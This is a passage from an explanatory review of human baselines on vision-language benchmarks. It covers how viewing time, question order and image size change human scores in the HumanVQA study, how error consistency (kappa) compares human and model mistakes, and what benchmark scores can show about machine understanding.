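The protocol leaves out how many questions each student answered, how many students answered each question, and whether the students covered all 1,505. It gives no individual scores, time limit or question order, and it doesn't mention practice or feedback. Graduate students from the same institution also prepared and checked the questions, so any of them who later took the test would have seen some of the answers. The paper doesn't state whether any did.

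To limit costs, the researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, scored 28.1% at low effort and 33.2% at high effort, so the best model might also have gained a few points at a higher setting. If the students could take as long as they liked, the difference in conditions favoured them.

The tasks may also have differed in two of the ten categories, where the answer is a box around part of the image. The models had to write the box's coordinates as four numbers, and an answer counted only if the overlap between its box and the correct box was more than half of the area they covered together. The students used a simple annotation program, and if it let them draw boxes with a mouse, they could answer much more easily.

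In one of these categories, finding the differences between two pictures, people scored 77.4% and no model reached 5%. The overall scores are plain averages of the ten categories, so we can recalculate them without these two. People then score 69.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 53.3%, which reduces the gap from 24 points to 16.

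## Viewing time, question order and image size

Researchers rarely report how long people could look at each image, how large it was on the screen, or whether people read the question first. Kang and colleagues measured how much these details matter in HumanVQA, their dataset of human answers to visual questions. People answered the same 960 questions under four viewing conditions, and their average accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 81.0%.

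### What benchmark reports leave out

The researchers first audited the 101 benchmark reports that VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing vision-language models, covered as of January 2026. GPT-4o located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the original paper.

A review of 101 reports found no human evaluation in 52 (51.5%). Another 28 (27.7%) include a human test but omit the number of participants, and the other 21 state it. One report states a time limit for its annotators, and one states the resolution of their screen.

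The report credited with stating the screen resolution is Wu and Xie (2023), which introduced V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs. But the 2023 version of that paper gives only the average resolution of the images, 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, and does not describe the people tested or their screen. It is therefore possible that no report gives screen details.

In 40 of the 47 reports with a numerical human score, the score is above 70%. Kang and colleagues stress that missing details don't mean the original tests were done carelessly. But a single percentage isn't enough to repeat a test or to tell whether a model took the same one.

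### Four ways to look at the same picture

Kang and colleagues drew 96 random items from each of ten benchmark sets. They kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer for each item, so chance accuracy was 50%.

The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or until the person pressed the space bar, and people read the question either before the image or only afterwards. The researchers call the 80-millisecond condition a "glimpse" when the question came afterwards and a "cued glimpse" when it came first. They call the self-paced condition "free viewing" when the question came afterwards and "guided search" when it came first.

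Eighty milliseconds is long enough to take in the gist of a scene, but usually too short to move the eyes to a second spot. A trace of the image can linger in the visual system after it disappears, which would give people more than 80 milliseconds of useful viewing. To limit this, a mask of visual noise replaced the image for 100 or 200 milliseconds. The mask also followed the self-paced images. In all four conditions, people answered after the image had disappeared.

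Online participants have screens of different sizes, so the same image file could be twice as wide for one person as for another. To correct for this, each participant held a credit card against the screen and resized a box until it matched the card. Cards have a standard size, so the box gave the number of pixels per inch on that screen, and the experiment could display images about 2.5, 4.2 or 6.7 inches wide on any computer. Participants were told to sit 22 inches away, but nobody could check whether they did.

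Each person saw an item under only one condition. The researchers split the 960 items into four groups of 240, and each person answered one group, with 60 items per condition. They rotated the conditions between people, so one person might glimpse an item that another could study at leisure. With image sizes also rotated, this design produced 96 versions of the test. The website assigned versions at random and never used 12 of them, but every item still received four to nine online answers in each condition.

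The main study had 100 online participants and 20 who came to a laboratory, where a chin rest kept them 17 inches from the screen. Another 33 people later took an online test with the original answer options. The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials in total.

Browsers don't always display images for exactly the intended time. Images meant to appear for 80 milliseconds had a median logged duration of 84 milliseconds online and 87 in the laboratory. In the laboratory, 16% of them lasted more than 100 milliseconds, probably because the same browser was also recording people's eye movements.

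### Viewing conditions and the ranking of models

The table shows the online participants' average accuracy and how many of the 20 models scored higher on the same items.

| | Image shown | Question first shown | Human accuracy | Models above people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | Self-paced | After the image | 75.8% | 7 |
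| Guided search | Self-paced | Before the image | 81.0% | 6 |

People scored 14.0 points higher in guided search than after a glimpse, with a 95% interval of 12.5 to 15.6. The difference is larger after correcting for guesses with the formula given earlier, by which people knew the answer to about 34% of the items after a glimpse and 62% in guided search.

Viewing time mattered more than question order. When people hadn't read the question, their accuracy was 8.8 points higher with unlimited time than with 80 milliseconds. Reading the question first added 5.2 points with unlimited time but only 1.8 points with 80 milliseconds, and that smaller gain could be chance. Knowing what to look for is probably most useful to people who have time to move their eyes. Free viewing without the question also demands more memory, since people have to retain whatever might turn out to matter.

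The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. The gap between a glimpse and guided search was 24.4 points on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, where people choose between two similar captions. On one item from another caption benchmark, all five people answered correctly in guided search, but only one of six did after a glimpse.

Image size had much less influence. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points from the smallest images to the largest. The duration of the mask made no measurable difference.

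The same model answers can therefore score above or below people, depending on how the people viewed the pictures. Seven of the 20 models beat people who had a glimpse but not people in guided search. The other two counts in the table follow from the models' published scores and are less stable, because one model leads the cued glimpse by 0.2 points and another leads free viewing by 0.1.

The six models that score above guided search are OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-6-Luna, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-3B lead it by only about 2.5 points, which a different sample of items could reduce or erase. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so more than six existing models would probably score above guided search.

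These human scores are averages over individual answers. A majority vote among the people who saw each item would score higher. Kang and colleagues don't list the vote's accuracy, but their counts of disagreements between models and the vote imply that it was about 89% in guided search, with ties counted as correct. Only Gemini-3.8-Flash, at 93.5%, is clearly above that. GPT-6-Luna and Qwen2.5-7B, both at about 88%, would be roughly level with the majority vote, though they are seven points ahead of the individual average.

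### Putting the answer options back

To check whether the two-option format affected the results, Kang and colleagues gave new participants 192 items from four of the benchmarks with all the original options, an average of four per item.

| | Two options | Original options |
|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| Cued glimpse | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| Free viewing | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Guided search | 73.6% | 57.8% |

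Human accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower with the original answer options than with two options. Nearly all of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, since chance accuracy is about 25% with the original options and 50% with two. By the guessing formula, people knew an estimated 44% of the answers in guided search with the original options and 47% with two. For free viewing, the estimate is about 34% or 35% in both formats. The extra wrong options seem to have misled people very little.

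The average accuracy of the 14 models that read the image and question together fell from 74.9% with two options to 56.5% with the original, larger set. Their estimated share of known answers fell from about 50% to 42%, so the extra options probably misled some of these models. On these items, eight of the 20 models beat guided search when given two options, and six did when given the original set.

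With two answer options, scores were 14.4 points higher under guided search than after a glimpse. With the original options, the gap was 16.7 points, so the two-option format didn't create the effect of viewing conditions.

### Published scores and measured scores

Three of the benchmarks in HumanVQA each already had a single published human score. The table compares these scores with the averages that Kang and colleagues measured.

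| | Published | Glimpse | Free viewing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 66.5% | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 65.1% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| V* | 98.95% | 48.0% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

The comparison is only approximate. The published scores cover whole benchmarks in their original format, while the measured scores cover 96 items each with two options. The studies also counted correct answers differently, which matters most for Winoground.

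*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The researchers hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After passing a ten-question test, workers saw one image and one caption at a time and answered whether the two matched. At least ten workers judged each of the 1,600 combinations.

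The human text score of 89.5% is a composite of these answers. It counts an example as correct if, for both images, more workers accepted the right caption than the wrong one. If six of ten workers accept the right caption for an image and five of ten accept the wrong one, that image counts as correct, although the workers were almost evenly divided.

Pooling raises the score, but requiring both images to be right lowers it. If 89.5% of the examples are fully correct, the share of single images with the right caption must be between 89.5% and 94.8%. Kang and colleagues report individuals' average accuracy on single images, so these two effects partly cancel when the scores are compared. The close match between 89.5% and 87.5% is encouraging for Winoground, but the two studies measured different things. The published 89.5% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 98%.

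Some of the workers' mistakes came from the format, which showed them one image and one caption at a time. For example, all ten workers accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images. Thrush and colleagues expected human scores to be much higher if people could see both images and both captions together.

MMVP's published human score is harder to reproduce. The benchmark consists of pairs of images that look clearly different to people but that CLIP, the model many vision-language models use to process images, encodes almost identically. One question asks whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which introduced MMVP, averaged the scores of four volunteers who answered the questions in random order.

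A pair counts only if both answers are right, so the volunteers' score of 95.7% means they answered between 95.7% and 97.9% of single questions correctly. That is 13 to 15 points ahead of people in guided search. The four volunteers may have been unusually careful, and they may have been able to keep the image open while answering. The paper doesn't describe their viewing time or screen, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed to the gap.

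### Why people did so badly on V*

The gap for V* is 38 points. The published 98.95% corresponds to 189 correct answers out of 191. People in HumanVQA were at chance after a glimpse of the image. Even in guided search, they knew only about 21% of the answers after correction for guessing.

V* questions are about details such as the colour of a clock or the material of a stool somewhere in a large, crowded photograph. Kang and colleagues suggest that many of these objects were too small to make out on the screen. The dimensions support this. The laboratory monitor was 1,920 pixels and 21.25 inches wide, so the largest images, at 6.7 inches wide, were about 605 pixels wide. The average V* photograph is 2,246 pixels wide, so even at that size the monitor displayed it with about 7% of its original pixels. An object 40 pixels wide in the original would shrink to about 11 pixels at the largest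 image size and four at the smallest.

Short viewing times may also be part of the explanation. An object 40 pixels wide would be about 3 millimetres wide on the screen at the largest size, and a person who found it could probably still name its colour. But finding it takes time, and self-paced views lasted a median of only two to three seconds across all the benchmarks. Some participants may have given up searching and guessed.

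Kang and colleagues note that larger images helped only a little, which would make sense if the objects were too small at every size tested. But the 2.7-point gain is an average over all ten benchmark sets, most of which don't depend on tiny details, so it is weak evidence about V*. A better test would let people zoom in. If their accuracy then rose to nearly 99%, the display was the problem. If it stayed low, the more likely causes are lack of effort or differences between the two groups of people.

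The models also received images at different levels of detail. LLaMA3.2-11B could process a picture as four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels, which is finer than people saw on the laboratory monitor. PaliGemma-3B received the whole picture at 224 by 224 pixels. Detail affects models' accuracy as well. When the researchers reduced the number of image segments that Qwen2.5-7B could process from 1,280 to 16, its accuracy across all items fell from 88% to 76%.

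### The recommended protocol

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard human test for future benchmarks. Of their four conditions, it is the closest to how researchers usually test models, giving them the question and the image together. People also agreed most often in this condition, with all of them giving the same answer to 45% of the items, compared with 22% after a glimpse.

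They also recommend giving people and models the same items, options and scoring. When a benchmark depends on small details, people should be able to zoom in or view the image at full resolution. Otherwise, the researchers should label the human score "display-limited". The report should state:

- how long the image was visible and when the question appeared
- the size and resolution of the image, and how far away people sat
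- how people gave their answers
- how many people answered each item and how often they agreed

This would take a benchmark paper only a short paragraph, and it would have settled most of the open questions about MMVP and V*.

Asking a model to imitate human viewers isn't a substitute for testing people. The researchers told 12 models to predict a person's answer under each viewing condition, such as seeing the image for 80 milliseconds. The accuracy of these predictions varied by at most three points between conditions, compared with 14 points for people.

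Guided search provides a standard reference, not a ceiling on human performance. People couldn't zoom in or look at the image again while answering. They were English-speaking adults, and the online participants all lived in the United States. The study didn't test open-ended questions. With only four to nine answers per item in each condition, the averages are much more reliable than the results for single items.

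### Which human condition is the fair counterpart

Guided search is a reasonable match for the models in HumanVQA. Kang and colleagues asked them for a single letter and capped their output at 8 to 50 tokens (word fragments), so they had no room to write out their reasoning. The match is imperfect because most of these models could use the image while answering, whereas people had to rely on memory.

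Six of the 20 models, unlike the rest, encode the image before they receive any text and then pick the option that fits it best. In that respect, they resemble people who see the image before the question. A computer's single pass through an image isn't equivalent to any particular number of milliseconds, so it isn't a reason to compare these models with people who only glimpsed the image. All six scored between 57% and 64%, so they rank below people whichever viewing condition is used.

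A model that reasons at length before answering can check each option against the picture, so it should be compared with people who can keep the image on the screen while they think and have a reason to take their time. Geirhos and colleagues offered their participants a bonus for accuracy. A similar bonus might encourage people to spend longer on each image than the two or three seconds they chose to spend in HumanVQA.

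A comparison should let people and models get the same information from the image. This matters more than giving them the same number of seconds, which isn't necessary because a model's speed depends on its hardware.

Wu and Xie built SEAL, a system that can crop and enlarge parts of an image, to go with the V* benchmark. It lists the objects it needs to find, predicts where they are likely to be and examines smaller and smaller sections of the photograph. Wu and Xie compare this to the way people zoom in on their phones. SEAL scored 75.4% on V*, while a version without the search scored 45.0%.

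SEAL, a system from 2023, scored 24 points below the published human score of 98.95%. It scored 15 points above the human score of 60.6% from guided search, even though most of its questions had four options and people had only two. The second comparison would make SEAL "superhuman" at finding small objects because it could enlarge the picture and people couldn't, so a fair test would let people zoom in too.

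The fixed-size view is still the right baseline for some claims, such as those about a system meant to help people who watch a small monitor. For a general claim about visual ability, researchers could test people on the same items with and without zoom to find out how many of their mistakes come from the display. Kang and colleagues list a zoom condition as future work.

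## Equal scores and different mistakes

Even when people and a model see the same pictures under the same conditions and get the same score, they may make mistakes on different pictures. Suppose people score between 72% and 87% on a benchmark and a model scores 80%. The model is within the human range, but its score shows only how many mistakes it made. It might fail on the items that most people find hard, or it might solve those and fail on items that almost everyone gets right. A model that favors one answer can also make most of its mistakes on one kind of item. In *FriendBench*, the best video model usually answered "stranger", so most of its mistakes were on pairs who knew each other.

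Even two people with the same score don't make identical mistakes, so the useful comparison is whether a model's mistakes overlap with a person's as much as another person's do.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency. Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. For observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and unrelated mistakes, the expected agreement is

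*c*exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Error consistency compares this with the observed agreement, *c*obs:

*κ* = (*c*obs − *c*exp)/(1 − *c*exp).

This is Cohen's kappa, which psychologists have long used to measure agreement between raters. It is 0 when the observers share as many mistakes as chance would produce, negative when they share fewer, and 1 when they miss exactly the same items.

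Take two observers who each get 80 of 100 items right. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Their kappa depends on how many of their 20 mistakes they share:

| Mistakes in common | Items both get right | Observed agreement | *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |

Both observers score 80% in every row, so a table of accuracies could not tell these cases apart.

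A small positive kappa can arise by chance. On 100 items, two observers with unrelated mistakes would share seven or more of them, for a kappa of at least 0.19, about 6% of the time. A kappa of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that the observers' mistakes are related.

Kappa can also be positive simply because some items are harder for everyone. A person and a model may both misclassify a blurred photograph, for example, but for different reasons. If both observers independently have a 95% chance of answering correctly on half of the items and a 65% chance on the rest, they will share about six mistakes per 100 items instead of four, for a kappa of 0.14.

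Kappa can't reach 1 when two observers differ in accuracy. On 100 images, an observer who scores 95% makes five mistakes. Even if an observer who scores 80% is wrong on the same five, kappa is just 0.35. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer a person or model gives. If one observer calls a bear a dog and the other calls it a chair, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

### Neural networks in 2020

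Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 neural networks trained on ImageNet, using existing answers from ten people in the Tübingen task, which showed each image for 200 milliseconds. The images included line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

The table shows average kappas for the 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

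| Observers compared | *κ* |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections, designed to resemble the primate visual system. It had the leading score on a benchmark that compares networks with brains, yet its mistakes were almost the same as an ordinary network's and barely overlapped with people's. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet were no closer to people on these pictures or on the line drawings, but they were somewhat closer on silhouettes.

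Pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another are a severe test for networks of this kind, which tend to go by texture when the correct answer is the shape. But the low overlap between human and machine mistakes on line drawings, which have no texture, suggests that texture doesn't fully explain the difference.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. They treat similar mistakes as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy, and point out that two different sorting algorithms can produce exactly the same output. Similar mistakes are not always necessary, however, because two people who see in the same way will still have a low kappa if most of their mistakes are random slips, such as clicking on the wrong icon. Random slips don't explain the difference between people and networks here,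 because the people agreed with each other well above chance.

### Which viewers a model resembles

HumanVQA has human answers to the same 960 questions under four viewing conditions, so it can show whether a model's mistakes resemble people's and which condition's viewers they resemble most. For each item and condition, Kang and colleagues took the majority answer of the online participants. They counted the items that either the model or the majority got right, but not both, and divided that count by the number expected if the model's mistakes were random.

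This disagreement ratio is approximately 1 − *κ*. A ratio of 1 means as many disagreements as expected by chance, and 0.8 means 20% fewer. For example, if SigLIP, one of the weaker models, made the same number of mistakes at random, it would disagree about 430 times with people who had only glimpsed the image. It disagreed about 370 times, for a ratio of 0.87.

The closest matches between a model and a human majority had a kappa of about 0.4. With no time limit, the average kappa between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63 when the question came first (guided search) and 0.51 when it came afterwards (free viewing). Models therefore resemble people less than people resemble each other, at least when people have time to look. After a glimpse, the kappa between people was only 0.37, so models had less of a common pattern to match.

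The six models that encode the image before they receive any text are called dual encoders. The other 14, called autoregressive models, read the image and question together.

Five of the six dual encoders made mistakes most like those of people who glimpsed the image before seeing the question. The sixth was closest to people who read the question before glimpsing the image. Among the autoregressive models, eight were closest to people in the guided search condition, three to those in the free viewing condition, and the three least accurate to those in one of the glimpse conditions.

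The pattern for whole families is more reliable than the match for any one model. Between four and eleven autoregressive models were closest to guided search, depending on how the researchers treated tied votes and measured agreement. It is safer to say that the autoregressive family as a whole resembles people who had time to look.

### Is it just accuracy?

All six dual encoders are less accurate than all 14 autoregressive models, and people are less accurate after only a glimpse. Weak models might therefore resemble hurried people only because both get many items wrong. Kang and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

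The researchers shuffled each model's correct answers among items that people found similarly difficult. This preserved the model's accuracy and its tendency to fail on hard items but removed any finer resemblance to people. After shuffling, every model looked more like the glimpse viewers than the guided-search viewers. Nine of the 14 autoregressive models, including all the strongest, were closer to the guided-search viewers than their shuffled versions were. Only one dual encoder was closer to the glimpse viewers than its shuffled version was. Accuracy and item difficulty are enough to explain the mistakes of most dual encoders, but not those of the best autoregressive models.

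The researchers also made 16 pairs, each with one dual encoder and one strong autoregressive model, and removed items that only the stronger model solved until the two scores were nearly equal. After that, no dual encoder was closest to guided search, while the autoregressive model still was in six pairs. This supports a difference between the families only modestly, because the autoregressive model was no longer closest to guided search in the other ten pairs. Choosing items by which model solved them may also have distorted the comparison.

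The models' resemblance to people depends on what they get from the picture, and the wording of the questions alone doesn't explain it. Without images, the models scored between 49% and 60%, where chance was 50%, and their mistakes didn't resemble those of any group of viewers. The difference between the families also remained on the items that each model missed without the image.

Telling a model to imitate people under a particular viewing condition changed between 9% and 60% of its answers, but the new answers were no closer to those people's answers.

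These results don't show that autoregressive models search an image as people do. Kang and colleagues describe them as similarities in which items are missed, not as evidence of shared mechanisms. The two families of models also differ in size, training data and training method. One comparison held the image encoder fixed. A version of CLIP used as a dual encoder was closest to the glimpse viewers, while LLaVA-1.5-13B, which passes that encoder's output to a language model, was closest to guided search. But LLaVA had additional training and a much larger language component, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of processing the image and question together.

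### Items that people miss and models solve

The most accurate model in HumanVQA, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5%, compared with 81.0% for individual people in guided search. Its mistakes still overlapped most with those of people in that condition. It missed about 62 items, and the human majority was right on 28 of them and wrong on the other 34 or so. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the model and the majority would have shared only about seven.

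Some of those 34 items may have wrong reference answers. Such items raise kappa because a careful person and a good model are both marked wrong on them. Faulty items can account for a larger share of observers' apparent mistakes when the observers are more accurate.

Each model also solved between 32 and 71 items that the guided-search majority missed. For the 11 strongest autoregressive models, 76% of these items came from V\*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA, although those benchmarks supplied only 30% of all items. On one V\* item, 13 of the 14 autoregressive models answered correctly, but no more than two of five people did in any condition.

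Many of these items depend on small details, and people couldn't zoom in, so these items don't show that models have better eyesight. People agreed with each other less on them (70%) than on items that both people and models solved (88%), as one would expect if some people were guessing.

The models' mistakes were more scattered. At least 85% of people in guided search solved each of 518 items. All 11 strong models solved 261 of these, and at least one model failed each of the other 257. But there were only two that nine or more models failed, so there was no large set of items that were easy for people and hard for models in general.

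### Alike on average, different item by item

How similar people and models seem also depends on how finely researchers compare them. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people and models could recognise an object's shape from different viewpoints. Each trial had three images, two of the same object from different angles and one of another object. The objects ranged from chairs and cars to invented abstract shapes. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials.

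The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0% was chance and 100% was perfect. People averaged 78%, and the best model, DINOv2-Giant, reached 44%. In a choice among three images, those scores correspond to about 85% and 63% correct. A small classifier trained on similar trials helped the model, so unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain the gap.

Types of trial that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the model, with a correlation of 0.58 between their average accuracies. Across individual trials, the correlation was only 0.35. Two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.95 and 0.93, so noise in the human data accounts for little of the difference. People took longer on trials where the model did badly, and where they looked did not match the parts of the image the model weighted most.

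The accuracy gap has since closed. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a network trained to estimate depth and camera position from several photographs of a scene. Without training on the task, it scored 83.0% on the same rescaled measure, compared with 78.9% for people, a difference that could be due to chance.

VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people would find difficult. The researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by the network's confidence, and average human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the least confident group to 92.5% in the most confident. The correlation across the groups was 0.83. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.35 from 2024, because averaging over many trials removes most of the variation between single trials. The correlation shows that the network and people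 find similar trials hard, but not that they make the same mistakes.

People took up to about a second longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers. Bonnen and colleagues caution that this match in timing may reflect the difficulty of the task, not a shared method. People look back and forth between the objects, whereas the network processes the images in a single pass.

### Tests designed for people

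Most visual benchmarks contain questions written for models, but psychologists and visualisation researchers designed tests of chart reading to reveal differences between people. In *Evaluating human and machine understanding of data visualizations*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) gave three such tests to four models and compared the results with existing answers from more than 1,600 people. They split the people into those who had taken algebra, calculus and statistics at high school and those who had taken only one or two of these subjects.

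Unlike kappa, the measure for two of the tests compared the actual answers, so two observers matched only if they gave the same one. The two groups of people matched on 68% of answers in each test, while models and people matched on 18% in one and 44% in the other. On a third test, which had numerical answers, the typical distance between answers, as a share of the chart's scale, was 0.05 between the two groups of people and 0.24 between models and people.

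These figures partly reflect the models' low scores. A model that is usually wrong can't often give the same answer as people who are usually right. On the test with 18% matches, the best model, GPT-4V, answered 34% of the questions correctly, and the other three averaged 5%. The comparison shows that the models' answers differed from people's, but not whether their mistakes differed more than expected given their accuracy.

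A larger study by the same group handled this better. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 851 items from six tests. For each item, they calculated the share of people who were right and the share of a model's repeated answers that were right, then correlated the two across items. Being worse by the same amount on every item doesn't lower a model's correlation. They also estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach given the limited number of people tested, by comparing one half of the participants with the other.

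No model came close to the ceiling. When the researchers grouped the items by kind of task, such as reading off a value or doing arithmetic, GPT-4V's results looked very similar to people's, with a correlation of 0.94, but that figure rests on only six averages. When they grouped the items by type of chart, the correlation was 0.40, which could be chance. GPT-4V did better than people on a few types, including pie charts where the answer had to be a number.

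Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with reading charts. One model gave an answer in a usable format only 32% of the time. Verma and colleagues therefore ran the comparison both with and without the unusable answers, and the models' patterns of mistakes differed from people's either way. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so these results don't show how current models' mistakes compare with people's.

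### How the mistakes changed in a decade

Another approach is to sort mistakes by type instead of by item. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on one-sentence descriptions of 200 images. Half came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and half were film scenes with complicated social behaviour, such as a boy yelping as a laughing nurse gives him an injection.

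Twenty people described each image, and 50 others voted for the best description, which became the reference. The researchers then took the four most popular and the four least popular of the remaining descriptions. They used numerical representations from language models to score how close these and the models' descriptions were in meaning to the reference.

On the film scenes, the four older models scored below the least popular human descriptions, while the five newer ones scored close to the most popular. Each human score combines descriptions that different people could have written for different images. Coming close to the top score is therefore impressive, because no single person had to achieve it across all the images. The newer models did about as well on 100 images that had never been online, so familiarity with the films doesn't explain their scores.

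Murlidaran and Eckstein distinguished five types of error:

- **Detection:** the model doesn't notice a relevant object.
- **Recognition:** it notices the object but takes it for something else, such as a lamp for a gun.
- **Hallucination:** it mentions something that isn't there.
- **Scene understanding:** it recognises a relevant object but leaves it out of the description.
- **Spatial dependence:** its description depends on different parts of the image from those that people's descriptions depend on.

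The older models made many errors of every type on the film scenes. In the newer models, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, only spatial dependence errors remained common enough to matter. These errors also reduced a description's similarity to the reference the least. Average similarity was 0.71 for descriptions without any identified error, 0.56 for those with a spatial dependence error, and 0.38 for those with a hallucination.

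The size of the decline is uncertain because the method changed along with the models. The researchers could inspect which objects the older models had detected. They couldn't do this with the newer models, so they asked follow-up questions about images where a model's description differed from people's. A leading question, such as whether someone is holding an object, could help a model detect something it had missed. The improvement itself isn't in doubt, because the large rise in similarity scores doesn't depend on these questions.

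The evidence for the remaining difference is weaker. To find out which parts of an image mattered, the researchers covered about a third of it at a time and measured how much the descriptions changed. The correlation between a model and people for each image therefore rests on three values. Three values can easily give a low correlation by chance, so some spatial dependence errors may be noise.

### When different mistakes matter

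A model doesn't need to make human mistakes to be good at a task, so a low kappa is not a defect in itself. This is a valid objection to all of these comparisons when the claim is about accuracy. Gemini-3.8-Flash's 93.5% would be just as high if it shared no mistakes with people. A model that was never wrong would have a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone who made mistakes, because its agreement with them would equal their accuracy, which is also the agreement expected by chance.

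Different mistakes do count against a claim that a model sees as people do. Besides a score inside the human range, such a claim requires at least that the model's mistakes overlap with people's about as much as people's overlap with each other, after allowing for differences in accuracy and for items that are hard for everyone. The HumanVQA models fall short of that, although the strongest autoregressive ones come closer than would be expected from their accuracy alone. Even a model that met this standard might reach its answers differently from people.

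Similarity also matters for predicting when a model will fail. People expect a model to struggle with questions they find hard and to be reliable on questions they find easy. If its mistakes don't follow human difficulty, people who check only the hard questions can miss mistakes on the easy ones. In HumanVQA, at least one strong model failed on about half of the items that nearly everyone solved. Different models failed on different items, so experience with one model would not have reliably predicted another's mistakes.

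When people and models check each other's work, it helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose the two observers who each score 80% are a person and a model, and each of the 100 questions has two options. If they share 12 mistakes, they disagree on 16 questions, and comparing their answers won't reveal the 12 shared mistakes. If they share four, they disagree on 32 questions, and the comparison misses only those four. Settling the disagreements can raise the score to at most 88% in the first case and 96% in the second, though the second has twice as many to settle.

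## What a score comparison can show about understanding

Papers that introduce visual benchmarks often talk about reasoning, perception or understanding, but their results tables contain only scores. Suppose people average 82% on a benchmark of spatial reasoning and a model gets 85%. A reader might take this to support any of three claims:

- The model answers these items at least as accurately as these people.
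- The model can reason about space, the ability that the benchmark is supposed to test.
- The model understands the scenes it sees.

A careful human test can establish a claim about accuracy. A claim about ability also needs evidence that the items are hard to solve without that ability. A claim about understanding also depends on what "understanding" means, which researchers disagree about.

### Meanings of "understanding"

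Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, tie human understanding to concepts, which they define as internal mental models of categories, situations and events, and of one's own state. These models include knowledge of causes, so people can use them to predict what will happen, imagine what would have happened otherwise, test their ideas by acting, and explain them to others. Mitchell and Krakauer acknowledge that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition.

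*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and discusses how to specify the system, the relation and the target. The claim "AI understands images" leaves all three vague. It is much easier to test whether a particular model, without tools, can tell which of two points in a photograph is nearer to the camera.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, distinguish several accounts of understanding, two of which matter here. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands something if it behaves in the right ways, which includes doing well on benchmarks. On model-based accounts, it also needs suitable internal representations of the world. A machine could therefore understand a scene on an ability-based account but not on a model-based one.

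In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that understanding requires a system to have an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to what it represents, and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

A benchmark score is direct evidence of understanding on an ability-based account, at least for the kind of task tested. On a model-based account it is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't show what produced the answers.

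### The argument from a high score

The usual argument that a model has an ability runs as follows:

1. Answering the items correctly requires the ability.
2. People score well on the items by using it.
3. The model scores as well as people under matched conditions.
4. Therefore, the model has the ability.

A human baseline can help support the premises about people's scores and the model's, but not the premise that the items require the ability. If people score 90% by reasoning about space, spatial reasoning is enough to solve most of the items, but there may be another way to solve them.

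A shortcut is a feature of the test items that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a text benchmark on which the language model BERT came close to human performance at judging which statement fits an argument. Other researchers found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the items to remove these clues, BERT's accuracy fell to roughly chance.

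### Questions that don't need the picture

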